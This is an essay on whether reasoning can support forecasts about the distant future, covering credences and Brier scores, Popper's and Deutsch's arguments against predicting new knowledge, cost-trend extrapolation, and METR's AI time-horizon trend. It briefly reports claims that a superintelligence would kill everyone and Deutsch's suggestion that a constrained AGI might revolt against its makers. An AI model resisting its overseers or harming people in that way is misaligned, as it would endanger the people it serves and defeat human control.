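# Whether Reasoning Can Establish Conclusions About the Distant Future, and What This Means for Forecasts of Transformative AI

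## What it means to know something about the distant future

Governments, companies and charities act on beliefs about the world decades ahead. A power station that opens this year may still run in 2060, and a charity that wants to prevent the next century's disasters needs some view of what they will be. Philosophers, economists and forecasters disagree about how well such beliefs can be justified. Some think that careful argument, or extrapolating a measured trend, can support confidence about events unlike anything in the past. Others think nobody can know such things, however good the argument looks. Artificial intelligence has intensified this old dispute, because some people who build AI systems expect them to transform the world within a few decades, and some fear that the systems will kill everyone.

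People disagree about whether anyone can know that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds at nearly everything, would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think argument can settle the matter, and they called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their online supplement to the book's opening, *Resources for Introduction*, begins with the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", and they count the fatal outcome among the easy ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody is in a position to make that call. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has grounds for any particular figure, though they do not argue that humanity will survive. They describe the figures on offer as "feelings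 dressed up as numbers". The commentator M.G. Siegler (2026) writes more bluntly, in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, that "no one knows" whether AI is about to end humanity, least of all the people who proclaim it.

Many people give probabilities for the distant future while admitting how little they know about it. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to found the field, called 10% "not unreasonable" and said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". This is consistent, because a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something, and he can give one while admitting that he has not found out whether it is true.

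### Five different claims

Much of the disagreement comes from treating five claims as one: that superintelligence is possible, that people will eventually build it, that they will build it by a certain date, that it will have certain features (such as goals of its own), and that building it would have certain consequences. Some of these claims are harder to establish than others, and the order of difficulty may be surprising.

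A family with a fifteen-year-old boiler knows that it can fail, and that it will fail one day if they never replace it. They can't name the month, and a plumber could give them only a rough range of years. They also don't know whether the problem will be a leak, a dead pump or something else. But they do know that if the boiler fails in January, the house will get cold, whichever part broke.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim, like saying that a house will get cold if its boiler breaks down in January. It doesn't predict whether or when anyone will build superintelligence. Yudkowsky has separately argued that one can know a danger is growing without knowing when it will arrive. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every eighteen months.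 Even if aliens vouched for the law, he points out, nobody could work out the year of destruction, because nobody knows the current minimum. The logic is sound, but families are sure about the boiler because millions of boilers have broken down, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence and watched what it did. The claim that everyone would die therefore has to rest on argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that argument can support a numerical probability for it.

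Claiming that something will happen "eventually" has a different weakness, which is that no year without the event can prove the claim wrong. The claim also requires more than the event being possible, since people might stop trying or a war might stop them.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts AI predictions along similar lines. Its categories are dated milestones, scenarios (if somebody builds a cheap, copyable human-level AI, mass unemployment follows), plans (scan a brain, run the scan on a computer, and you will have AI), and general statements about the field, including proofs of impossibility. The paper's test for a prediction is whether accepting it changes what one expects to see. Under that test, some grand claims predict much less than they seem to. For example, one author's proof that no intelligence can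 outperform every other in all circumstances still allows for a machine that outperforms every human in every situation humans will ever meet.

Armstrong and his colleagues found that predicted dates for milestones were widely scattered, with no sign of convergence and no visible difference between experts and non-experts. This is a reason to distrust predictions of when a milestone will be reached, but it does not bear on claims about what would follow if it were. However, those conditional claims cannot be tested against events until the condition is met, so their lack of failures so far is not evidence that they are reliable.

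### Distance as change, and transformative AI

Astronomers can already give the path of the total solar eclipse that will cross Cornwall on 23 September 2090. Although the eclipse is many years away, it is close in the sense that matters to a forecaster, because nothing the calculation depends on will have changed by then. Whether and how spectators will photograph the eclipse is a far more distant question in this sense, even though it concerns the same day.

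How distant a forecast is depends less on the number of years than on how much of what it relies on will have changed by then. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than any associated with the Black Death, the scientific revolution or the world wars. By those measures, a person in 1100 who guessed that the next century would resemble the last would have done quite well, while the same guess in 1800 would have failed badly. If AI brings about another change of that size within twenty years, a forecast about the world twenty years from now is a forecast about the distant future.

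Transformative AI is the usual name for AI that would do this. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has since changed its name, introduced its definition in 2016. In its *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky applied the term to AI that sets off a change comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out that this definition concerns effects on the world, whereas "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across many tasks, concerns what a system can do.

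According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers use "transformative AI" for AI that brings changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others reserve it for much larger changes. Muehlhauser complains that most newcomers picture the smaller change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), find it far from obvious what would make a change "comparable to the industrial revolution". The problem of distance arises with the larger sense, AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

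Even within the large sense, the forecast date can depend on how transformative AI is defined. *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* includes a definition from the research group Epoch under which a system could qualify before it leaves the laboratory, as long as deploying it widely would cause such a change. Under Karnofsky's definition, the change has to happen first. Two forecasters who agree about everything that will happen could therefore give dates years apart.

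### Credences, scores and ignorance

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Irving's "about 50%" is a credence of about 0.5. Such numbers often combine several of the five claims. Suppose two people both think superintelligence would have a 50% chance of killing everyone soon after somebody built it. One gives a 10% chance that somebody builds it early enough for that to happen this century, and the other gives 80%. Their credences in extinction by this route this century are then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Someone who saw only these results might think the two people disagreed about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

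Forecasters judge credences by comparing them with what happens. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A speaker in a Future of Life Institute interview explains that if a well-calibrated person gives 50% to each of a hundred events, about fifty should occur. The speaker adds that calibration alone is easy to achieve, since a person can get it by saying 50% to everything.

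The Brier score also rewards forecasters who are confident and usually right. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A person who says 0.9 and is right nine times in ten therefore averages 0.09, while a person who always says 0.5 gets 0.25.

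Testing a forecast requires a clear question and a date on which somebody can check the answer. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made forecasting tournaments famous, demanded both. Harford observes that "set a deadline and wait" does not fully work for a prediction that all humans will die, because nobody would be left to confirm it if it came true. Tetlock is now involved in a project that has AI forecasters predict smaller disasters as well, down to a loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, which people could observe. Whether skill at predicting those would carry over to predicting extinction is an open question.

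Narayanan and Kapoor think that a track record cannot help much here. Their argument compares a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who also knows it but never says less than 1%, and so exaggerates every rarer danger. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first gets the better Brier score. The figure depends heavily on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions, so that luck in the questions outweighs the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, the number falls to roughly a hundred thousand. Nobody answers that many either, so the conclusion still holds.

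When a personal record is missing, a forecaster can use a base rate, which is how often the event has happened in a set of comparable past cases, known as a reference class. Insurers do this with drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a scale by how clear the right reference class is. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. For car accidents, the choice of past data might shift the estimate by 20%. The right comparison is much less clear for political upheavals, and they argue that none exists for extinction by AI.

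At the far end of that scale, ordinary risk gives way to deep uncertainty. A gambler with a fair die faces risk because he knows the odds but not which face will come up. Under deep uncertainty, one cannot defend any particular odds. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026) illustrates a mixture of the two with a die of which one has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But the three unseen faces could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. A cautious person might therefore answer "between 1/6 and 4/6", and a range held in place of a single number is called an imprecise credence.

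Lohn thinks that ignorance of this kind dominates the question of AI catastrophe. In one study he cites, a group of concerned experts put the probability at 0.25 and a group of skeptics put it at 0.001. He shows that an estimate of 0.25 could come from someone with solid evidence, a quarter of which points to catastrophe, or from someone with almost no evidence, split in the same proportion, and a minister would want to know which. Asking experts to report their ignorance separately seems clearly better than asking for one number, but they still have to guess how ignorant they are.

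### Who holds what

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) usefully divides the debate into "transformationalists," who think AGI will transform society, and "skeptics," who doubt it. It sets aside whether AGI would be good or bad. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing, which differ in how much they think anyone can claim about the long run.

| Camp | What its members hold | Named holders |
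|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalists | Technology is bound to transform humanity | Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil |
| Weak transformationalists | It probably will, on conditions that could fail | Nick Bostrom |
| Weak skeptics | Long-run forecasting is worth doing, but growth levels off | Theodore Modis |
| Strong skeptics | Nobody can usefully forecast technology that far ahead | Margaret Boden, Daron Acemoglu |

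Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote in 1983 that he was surer of the outcome than of the process that would produce it. He later named three forces behind it: accelerating technology, machines that improve machines, and competition to get there first. Kurzweil, an inventor, accepts that each technology levels off but argues that a faster-improving one replaces it, and he expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. For Bostrom, a philosopher, the conclusion depends on present trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible, both of which he thinks likely but cannot guarantee. Modis fits curves to history as Kurzweil does, but finds that they flatten. Boden, a philosopher of AI, distrusts such forecasting altogether. Acemoglu, an economist, refused to estimate AI's economic effects more than ten years ahead.

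Modis and Kurzweil both think reasoning can reach decades ahead, while Boden disagrees. Both men fit curves to data and disagree about the curve's shape, and Kurzweil says they differ only about how soon it bends. Another version of strong skepticism rests more on logic than on caution. The philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch argue that nobody can predict knowledge that nobody has yet created.

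Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement between the camps to three questions. Can people build a non-biological intelligence, and would they recognise it? Over what span of time does it make sense to predict technology? Will innovations outpace bottlenecks, keep pace with them, or fall behind? They hold that no answer to these questions can be scientifically proven, and that anyone who believes AGI is coming soon must defend a demanding answer to all three, including exponential progress.

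That last requirement seems too strong. Exponential progress matters for predicting that something will happen "soon", but predicting that it will happen "eventually" requires only steady progress and no permanent barrier. The third question is also not as far beyond evidence as they suggest. They cite economists' finding that research productivity may be halving about every thirteen years, a measurement that bears on where technology is going but does not settle it.

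If enough powerful competitors believe that AGI is inevitable, each will race to build it first, so the belief may help make itself true. Predicting an eclipse, by contrast, has no effect on whether it happens. This effect is hard to show on a map of predictions, and for some people it is a reason to stop treating the future mainly as something to predict. The investor Peter Thiel recommends conviction, by which he means deliberately committing to one particular future as a plan to carry out, without assigning it a probability. The economist Tyler Cowen accepts that nobody can foresee where AI leads and argues for going ahead anyway. Neither man fits in the table, because neither bases his case on a forecast of whether AI will transform the world.

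## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper claimed to have shown by logic alone that nobody can predict the future course of history. He thought this was a stronger reason to distrust long-range forecasts than the one most skeptics give, which is how often forecasters have been wrong. If he was right, one can dismiss a forecast of transformative AI without looking at the forecaster's record, because no amount of skill could have justified it.

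### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the view that the main job of social science is to predict history and that it can do so by finding the laws or trends behind it. He had Marxism chiefly in mind, because he took Marx to claim that economic laws doom capitalism. The core of his argument, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out, has three steps:

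1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper inferred that history can have no equivalent of theoretical physics, and that historicism collapses.

Hardly anyone disputes that knowledge shapes history, so whether Popper's argument succeeds depends mostly on his claim that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow. His short argument for this claim is that if people could say today what they will discover tomorrow, they would have discovered it today. Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, illustrates the point with a story from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. In the Old Stone Age, a man predicts that somebody will invent the wheel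 within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is. The man describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, and then stops, because he has just invented the wheel by describing it and nobody is going to invent it now.

Popper admitted that his short argument was not a formal proof. He published one in *The Open Universe* in 1982 and credited the technique to Alan Turing. He concluded that no scientific predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The attempt could succeed only after the results were in, which is too late for a prediction. Even so, a predictor can know something about a result before reaching it. A schoolboy dividing 8,413,972 by 17 cannot give the answer until he has worked it out, but he can see at once that it will have six digits before the decimal point.

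Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues instead that Popper's claim about knowledge is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know and we don't, then of course we don't know it. Suppose a professor tells his students that they will get some exam questions wrong, because they can't know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, logic alone cannot show that people will discover important things that nobody foresaw.

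This objection seems right, though it weakens Popper's argument less than it might appear to. Many past discoveries were unanticipated, and Mises Wire would predict more of them. But the argument then rests on the historical record as well as on logic, and anyone who expects unforeseen discoveries is predicting something about how knowledge will grow.

Popper left room for many forecasts. An economist, for example, can still test a theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Popper ruled out predicting history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences it, and most of the later dispute is about how large that influence is.

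### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who pioneered the theory of quantum computing, draws heavily on Popper in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He distinguishes prediction from prophecy. A prediction follows from a good explanation, which for Deutsch means one that is hard to change without ruining it. For example, the tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons, and we can predict from it that Cornwall will have a winter in 2090. A prophecy claims to know something that depends on ideas nobody has had yet.

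In the interview *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch gave Joe Walker the example of someone in 1900 trying to forecast how the world would produce energy. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could yield usable power. Deutsch then supposes that the forecaster learns by magic that nuclear power is coming. The forecaster might conclude that fossil fuels would fade by the middle of the century and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. Even with this knowledge, the forecast would be wrong, because the forecaster could not know that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power.

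Deutsch still thinks some forecasts are reasonable. Astronomers predict the orbit of Mars, although people might one day learn how to move the planet and decide to do it. He accepts the prediction because it would take extreme changes in the human condition for anyone to interfere. He also accepts that people will change the atmosphere more than they already have, because the best available explanations imply it. He regards both forecasts as conjectures whose rivals have failed under criticism. But in accepting the Mars forecast, he makes a judgment about future knowledge, since he assumes it won't lead anyone to disturb the orbit. His rule therefore allows a forecast if one can explain why undiscovered ideas won't affect it.

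Deutsch is stricter about probabilities. *The Unknowable Future*, on the site noah's notes, quotes his claim that where new knowledge will significantly affect the course of events, no good explanation can predict the outcome "or the probability of an outcome". People in 1900 had not thought of the internet, so they could not give it a probability, even a low one. Deutsch accepts probabilities that come from a physical process somebody understands, such as shuffling cards. One can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, but he thinks there is no way to estimate the chance for objects from the distant Oort cloud or another part of the galaxy. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. When Walker asked whether to use figures like this, Deutsch answered "absolutely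 not".

The force of this argument depends largely on what a probability is. Deutsch treats it as a property of the pack of cards, not of a player's beliefs about the pack. In that sense, human extinction by 2100 may well have no probability. But Ord's one in six is a credence, or degree of belief, and people can have beliefs about matters that no physical theory covers.

In a comment on *david deutsch on how to think about the future*, a listener at a talk Deutsch gave in 2011 describes his proposal for getting such a number from anyone. A person must bet on a claim but can choose which side to take. Suppose he would win £3 if he backs the claim and it is true, or £1 if he bets against it and it is false, and he can't decide between them. Then the two bets are worth the same to him, so if p is his credence in the claim, 3 × p = 1 × (1 − p), and p is 1/4.

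The bet shows that a person can always be made to state a probability, but not that the probability is well founded, since someone with no evidence will state one as readily as an expert. Nobody in 1900 could have taken a bet about the internet, because nobody could have written down its terms. Deutsch's argument is strong for events that nobody can yet describe, but his ban on probabilities is much harder to defend when people can already state the question. A drug company doesn't know whether its trial will succeed, and the result will be new knowledge, but the company can learn a good deal from how often similar trials have succeeded.

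### Masrani and Daniel

Strong longtermism is the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very distant future. Masrani argues that longtermists are historicists in Popper's sense, who have replaced laws of history with expected values. (An expected value is the sum of each outcome's worth multiplied by its probability.) His main example is a revised draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which estimates the number of future lives under six scenarios by multiplying centuries by lives per century. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species, that gives 10⁴ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴ lives. If digital people fill the Milky Way, it gives 10¹¹ × 10³⁴ = 10⁴⁵. Masrani calls this making one mistake six times. The largest figure is 10³¹ times the smallest, so we can learn very little from the estimates about how many people there will be. Their defenders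 could answer that they were only meant to show how much is at stake if people survive, not to forecast the population.

Masrani also thinks the view is morally dangerous. Popper recalled that as a young man he fell into what he called a trap. Communists claimed to know scientifically that socialism was coming, so anyone who resisted it shared the blame for the deaths on the way. Masrani sees the same pattern in *The Precipice*, where Ord urges humanity to make itself safe from extinction before anything else and writes that "The rest can wait". The comparison is unfair to Ord in one respect, because he gives humanity a one in six chance of catastrophe within a century and so does not believe that a happy ending is inevitable. It better fits people who think that superintelligence is bound to come and that their duty is to help it along.

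Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised several objections, which Masrani summarizes and answers. Daniel pointed out that astronomers and climate scientists do predict far ahead, so some long-range prediction is possible. Popper allowed predictions of what will happen under certain conditions, and Daniel asked why those weren't enough for longtermists. He also thought that Popper's claim could not be true in the everyday sense of "predict" that people use when they make plans. The effects of climate change in 2100 depend on future politics and technology, which Popper would call unpredictable, yet nobody concludes that governments should do nothing about climate change. Daniel thought that forecasting misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend, is harder than forecasting the climate but is the same kind of problem.

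Masrani replies that the two problems differ because climate forecasts rest on laws and AI forecasts rest on trends. A law holds everywhere and always. Gravity will bring Halley's Comet back in 2061, and the physics of greenhouse gases guarantees that adding more of them will warm the planet. A trend is only a pattern in past data that can stop at any time. A child who grows from one foot to two feet tall between her first and second birthdays will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. Popper thought that treating trends as laws was the central mistake of historicism.

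The distinction is real, but it separates climate from AI less cleanly than Masrani's argument requires. We can use physics to estimate roughly how much warming follows from a given amount of carbon dioxide, but not how much people will emit, which depends on what they invent and how they vote. A forecast for 2100 therefore combines laws with guesses about society, as Daniel said. Masrani partly concedes this in an appendix, where he relies on the statistician Nate Silver to argue that only the modest climate findings deserve confidence, not detailed forecasts eighty or a hundred years out. He can keep his position this way, but only by giving up much of what people ordinarily mean by climate prediction.

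Masrani also dismisses Daniel's conditional forecasts too quickly. Daniel's example was that *if* Moore's law continued, computing power equal to a brain's would cost so many dollars in so many years. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Masrani objects that nothing guarantees the trend will last, but Daniel's sentence doesn't claim that it will, so it is the sort of prediction Popper permitted. However, nobody can act on such a forecast without some opinion about whether the trend will continue, and a longtermist who wants to spend money based on it has to supply one.

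Daniel and Masrani both cite *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth* as failures that support their side. Daniel blames planning only around the parts of the future that look well defined, while Masrani blames mistaking trends for laws. Masrani's explanation fits *The Population Bomb* better, because its predicted famines assumed exponential population growth with no technical or social progress. *The Limits to Growth* is a weaker example of failure than either of them suggests. The conclusion Masrani quotes is that a collapse would follow by 2072, which is still decades away, if growth trends did not change, and the next conclusion is that people could change them.

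### What undiscovered ideas leave predictable

MacIntyre's story concerns radically new concepts, but people can often say what an invention will do without having the concept that makes it work. Although the Stone Age man could not describe the wheel without inventing it, he could have correctly predicted that somebody would find a way to move a heavy stone with half as many people. Mises Wire mentions that some people at the start of the twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to build a set.

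People can also describe things that never happen. Alchemists could say precisely what turning lead into gold would mean, but they failed to do it for centuries. Being able to state a goal makes a forecast possible, but the forecaster still needs a reason to think somebody will reach it, and a further reason to put a date on it.

One source of such reasons is a steady rate. The prices of some technologies have fallen fairly regularly for decades, although nobody could have listed the improvements in advance. Another is a known difference in ability. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, since if he could he would play just as well, but he can be nearly certain that he will lose. A follower of Deutsch would reply that chess is a closed game with fixed rules and a clear definition of winning, while history has no such rules and new ideas keep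 changing what is possible. That seems a fair limit on the example. The example shows that someone can know the outcome of a process without knowing the steps, but one has to understand the process pretty well before relying on this kind of prediction.

Mises Wire argues that even if Popper were right, a Marxist could be right too, because someone could know that capitalism will fall without knowing all the important developments to come. The natural Popperian answer is that nobody can rule out an unforeseen discovery that rescues capitalism. Yet Deutsch himself praises a similar forecast. He told Walker that critics unfairly vilified the book *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, since it explained why the Soviet system could not last. He said it was only five years out, though the country broke up in 1991, seven years after the date in the title. The book's author could not have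 known what anyone would invent in the 1980s, but he didn't need to, because he thought the system was failing for reasons that no likely invention would remove.

Popper's argument proves that nobody can state the content of ideas that nobody has had, so a forecast that depends on that content is a guess. The argument leaves open whether a particular rate will hold, or a particular outcome will arrive, regardless of what people discover. A forecaster who claims that one will must explain why undiscovered ideas are unlikely to upset the conclusion, and we cannot use Popper's argument to judge that explanation in advance.

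The same burden falls on people who forecast that things will go well. Deutsch accepts this in principle, and noah's notes quote him as saying of blind optimism and blind pessimism, "Both are prophetic". But he also argued in the 2011 talk that attempts to extract unknowable answers from existing knowledge will be biased towards bad outcomes. The post about the talk raises the question of how anyone could know which way a forecast errs if the right answer is unknowable. A possible reply is that forecasters can see today's problems but not tomorrow's solutions, so they leave the solutions out. However, they also leave out tomorrow's problems. For example, somebody in 1900 who failed to foresee nuclear power stations also failed to foresee nuclear weapons.

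*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a mostly admiring essay, observes that Deutsch seems to object most strongly to gloomy forecasts. It quotes his statement in *The Beginning of Infinity* that "Illness and old age are going to be cured soon", and certainly within the next few lifetimes. When Walker raised this passage with him, Deutsch said that if he had written that people would solve the problem within a given time, that was prophecy and he should not have put it that way. He could still defend the claim that nothing in known biology requires people to die of old age.

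### Applying the argument to AI

Deutsch thinks that artificial general intelligence is possible because a computer can in principle emulate any physical object, including a brain. According to *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, he expects it to come from a philosophical breakthrough, a theory of how brains create explanations, rather than from making existing systems larger, and nobody can predict when someone will have that idea. He also thinks the usual worry about controlling such an AI is mistaken. In his view, an AI that could create new explanations would be a person, able to revise its goals as people do, and constraining it would be a form of slavery that might provoke the revolt its makers feared. He expects moral knowledge to improve along with technical knowledge.

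Some of Popper's followers have applied his argument to AI 2027, a detailed scenario that follows AI towards superintelligence over a few years. They argue that AI 2027 extrapolates the growth of knowledge, which they say Popper showed to be impossible, and that admitting uncertainty about the dates doesn't help, because the scenario still assumes that superintelligence will arrive. Masrani similarly calls the claim that we will have AGI in the next fifty years "completely nonsensical", in contrast to the claim that the sun won't explode tomorrow.

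This argument works better against the details of such a scenario than against its central forecast. A story that says what researchers will try in a given month, and how governments will respond, depends on many ideas that nobody has had yet, and the real future can diverge from the story at each one. Somebody who predicts that AI will soon be able to do most research work is, like the Stone Age man with the heavy stone, describing what a system will do without claiming to know how it will work inside. That prediction may be wrong because a trend breaks or because the task is harder than it looks, but both it and the opposite prediction are coherent.

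If nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, nobody can predict that the missing breakthrough is far away. *Overconfident Pessimism* makes this point about scientists who say that the future of technology is very hard to foresee, then insist that a particular technology is many decades off. Ignorance should widen the range of plausible dates in both directions. Some of Deutsch's followers narrow it instead. They say the growth of knowledge cannot be forecast, yet they predict that AI will automate narrow tasks and remain a tool, without causing long-term unemployment.

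Deutsch's own claim that a theory of explanation has to come first is not quite open to that charge, since he offers a reason for it, but the reason is weaker than he makes it sound. Natural selection produced minds that create explanations, and it did so without a theory of how they do it. Perhaps engineers who train very large systems by trial and error can't do the same, but we would need evidence about those systems to know, and *The Beginning of Infinity* was published before any of them existed. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* suggests that the book tended to underrate how far AI would advance over the following decade.

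His confidence about how an AGI would behave conflicts with his own principle. If an AGI would create explanations that nobody can foresee, then nobody can foresee what it will conclude about right and wrong. The hope that it will become kinder as it becomes more intelligent is a forecast about the content of future knowledge. Anyone who says that an AGI would kill everyone faces the same difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that nearly anything a superintelligence might think of would be fatal, though they don't claim to know what it would think of. Similarly, a beginner expects to lose to a grandmaster whichever opening the grandmaster plays. Because of Popper's argument, they have to defend their claim, but the argument does not refute it.

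## Extrapolating a trend

A forecaster who cannot describe future inventions can still measure how fast something has been improving and assume it will keep improving at that rate. Popper's argument does not rule this out, because the forecast requires only that people keep inventing at about the usual pace, whatever they invent.

Forecasters usually assume that a quantity changes by the same percentage each year, not by the same amount. If a price starts at p₀ and changes at rate μ, after t years it is p₀e^(μt), with μ negative when the price is falling. The logarithm of the price changes by μ every year, so the points make a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and the forecaster extends the line. People tend to describe growth by its doubling time. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, so a small error in the doubling time soon becomes a large error in the predicted quantity.

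Extrapolation requires an existing trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare three sources of electricity. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. Nuclear power, which is about as old, generally became two or three times more expensive. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no overall trend. Someone who assumed in 1960 that new technologies get cheaper would have been right about solar power but wrong about nuclear power.

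### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent. If a shortage pushes up the price of solar panels one year, the next year's change starts from the higher price, with no tendency to return to the earlier trend.

Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, and let σ be the typical size of a shock. A forecast τ years ahead can then go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year, and because the variances of independent shocks add up, they contribute σ²τ. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m noisy changes, so the estimate has a variance of σ²/m. He repeats that mistake every year, which makes it τ times as large by the end and its variance τ² times as large. Adding the two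 gives

error variance ≈ σ²(τ + τ²/m).

With ten past changes, a forecast five years ahead has a variance of σ²(5 + 25/10) = 7.5σ², and a forecast twenty years ahead has a variance of σ²(20 + 400/10) = 60σ². The variance is eight times as large, so the typical error, which is its square root, is about 2.8 times as large. For solar panels σ is about 0.15, so the forecast would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5 after five years and 3.2 after twenty. Panels have been getting about 10% cheaper each year, which would cut their price to roughly a seventh after twenty years, so the forecaster could still be fairly sure that the price would fall.

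The two terms are equal when τ = m. When a forecast extends further ahead than the data go back, error in the estimated slope therefore contributes more uncertainty than random shocks during the forecast period.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, beer and polystyrene, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. At every possible date, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and used it to forecast the cost in each later year on record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, and they used the 6,391 that were for no more than twenty years ahead. The squared errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large, because shocks in nearby years tended to be similar. For example, a year of unusually slow progress tended to be followed by another.

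Farmer and Lafond corrected for the streaks, which considerably changes the estimated chance of unlikely outcomes. They estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The uncorrected formula gives about 1% with the same inputs.

They also found that forecasts improved with more past data, up to sixteen years. More than about eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this. Measuring progress against the amount produced instead of time does not seem to help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that they usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

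This is good evidence that extrapolation can work decades ahead, and that its errors can be roughly estimated in advance. But the test slightly overstates how well extrapolation works, because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at their whole records and dropped thirteen others, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the middle of one of those records could not have known that the improvement would last. Most of the 53 are also chemicals. All the forecasts are about costs, so the test does not show how well anyone can predict what people will do with a product once it is cheap.

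### When will AI do a month's work?

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To measure task length, METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then gives the same tasks to a model, fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The model may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

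In its table of January 2026, METR (2026) gave a time horizon of 320 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic had released on 24 November 2025. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. Dividing 10,020 by 320 gives 31.3, which is just under five doublings. METR's doubling time depends on how far back one starts, so there are three answers to when a model will reach a month:

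| Models included | Doubling time | A 167-hour horizon arrives in |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which puts a working month between 3.8 and 5.9 doublings away. Combining the extremes gives dates from October 2026 to January 2029. METR has corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting since January, so these are no longer its latest estimates.

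Farmer and Lafond's results favor using the longest record, provided that the process behind it has stayed the same. The 89-day figure comes from less than two years of models, which is very little data for estimating a slope. But if AI companies now train their models differently, the early models are evidence about a process that no longer exists. Choosing between 89 days and 196 therefore requires a view about what has been causing the progress.

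METR's trend is also faster than any that Farmer and Lafond tested. The fastest of their 53 technologies was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months, while METR's slowest doubling time is six and a half months. They found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. The comparison is loose because task length and cost are different kinds of measure, but it suggests that METR's trend may be less steady than most.

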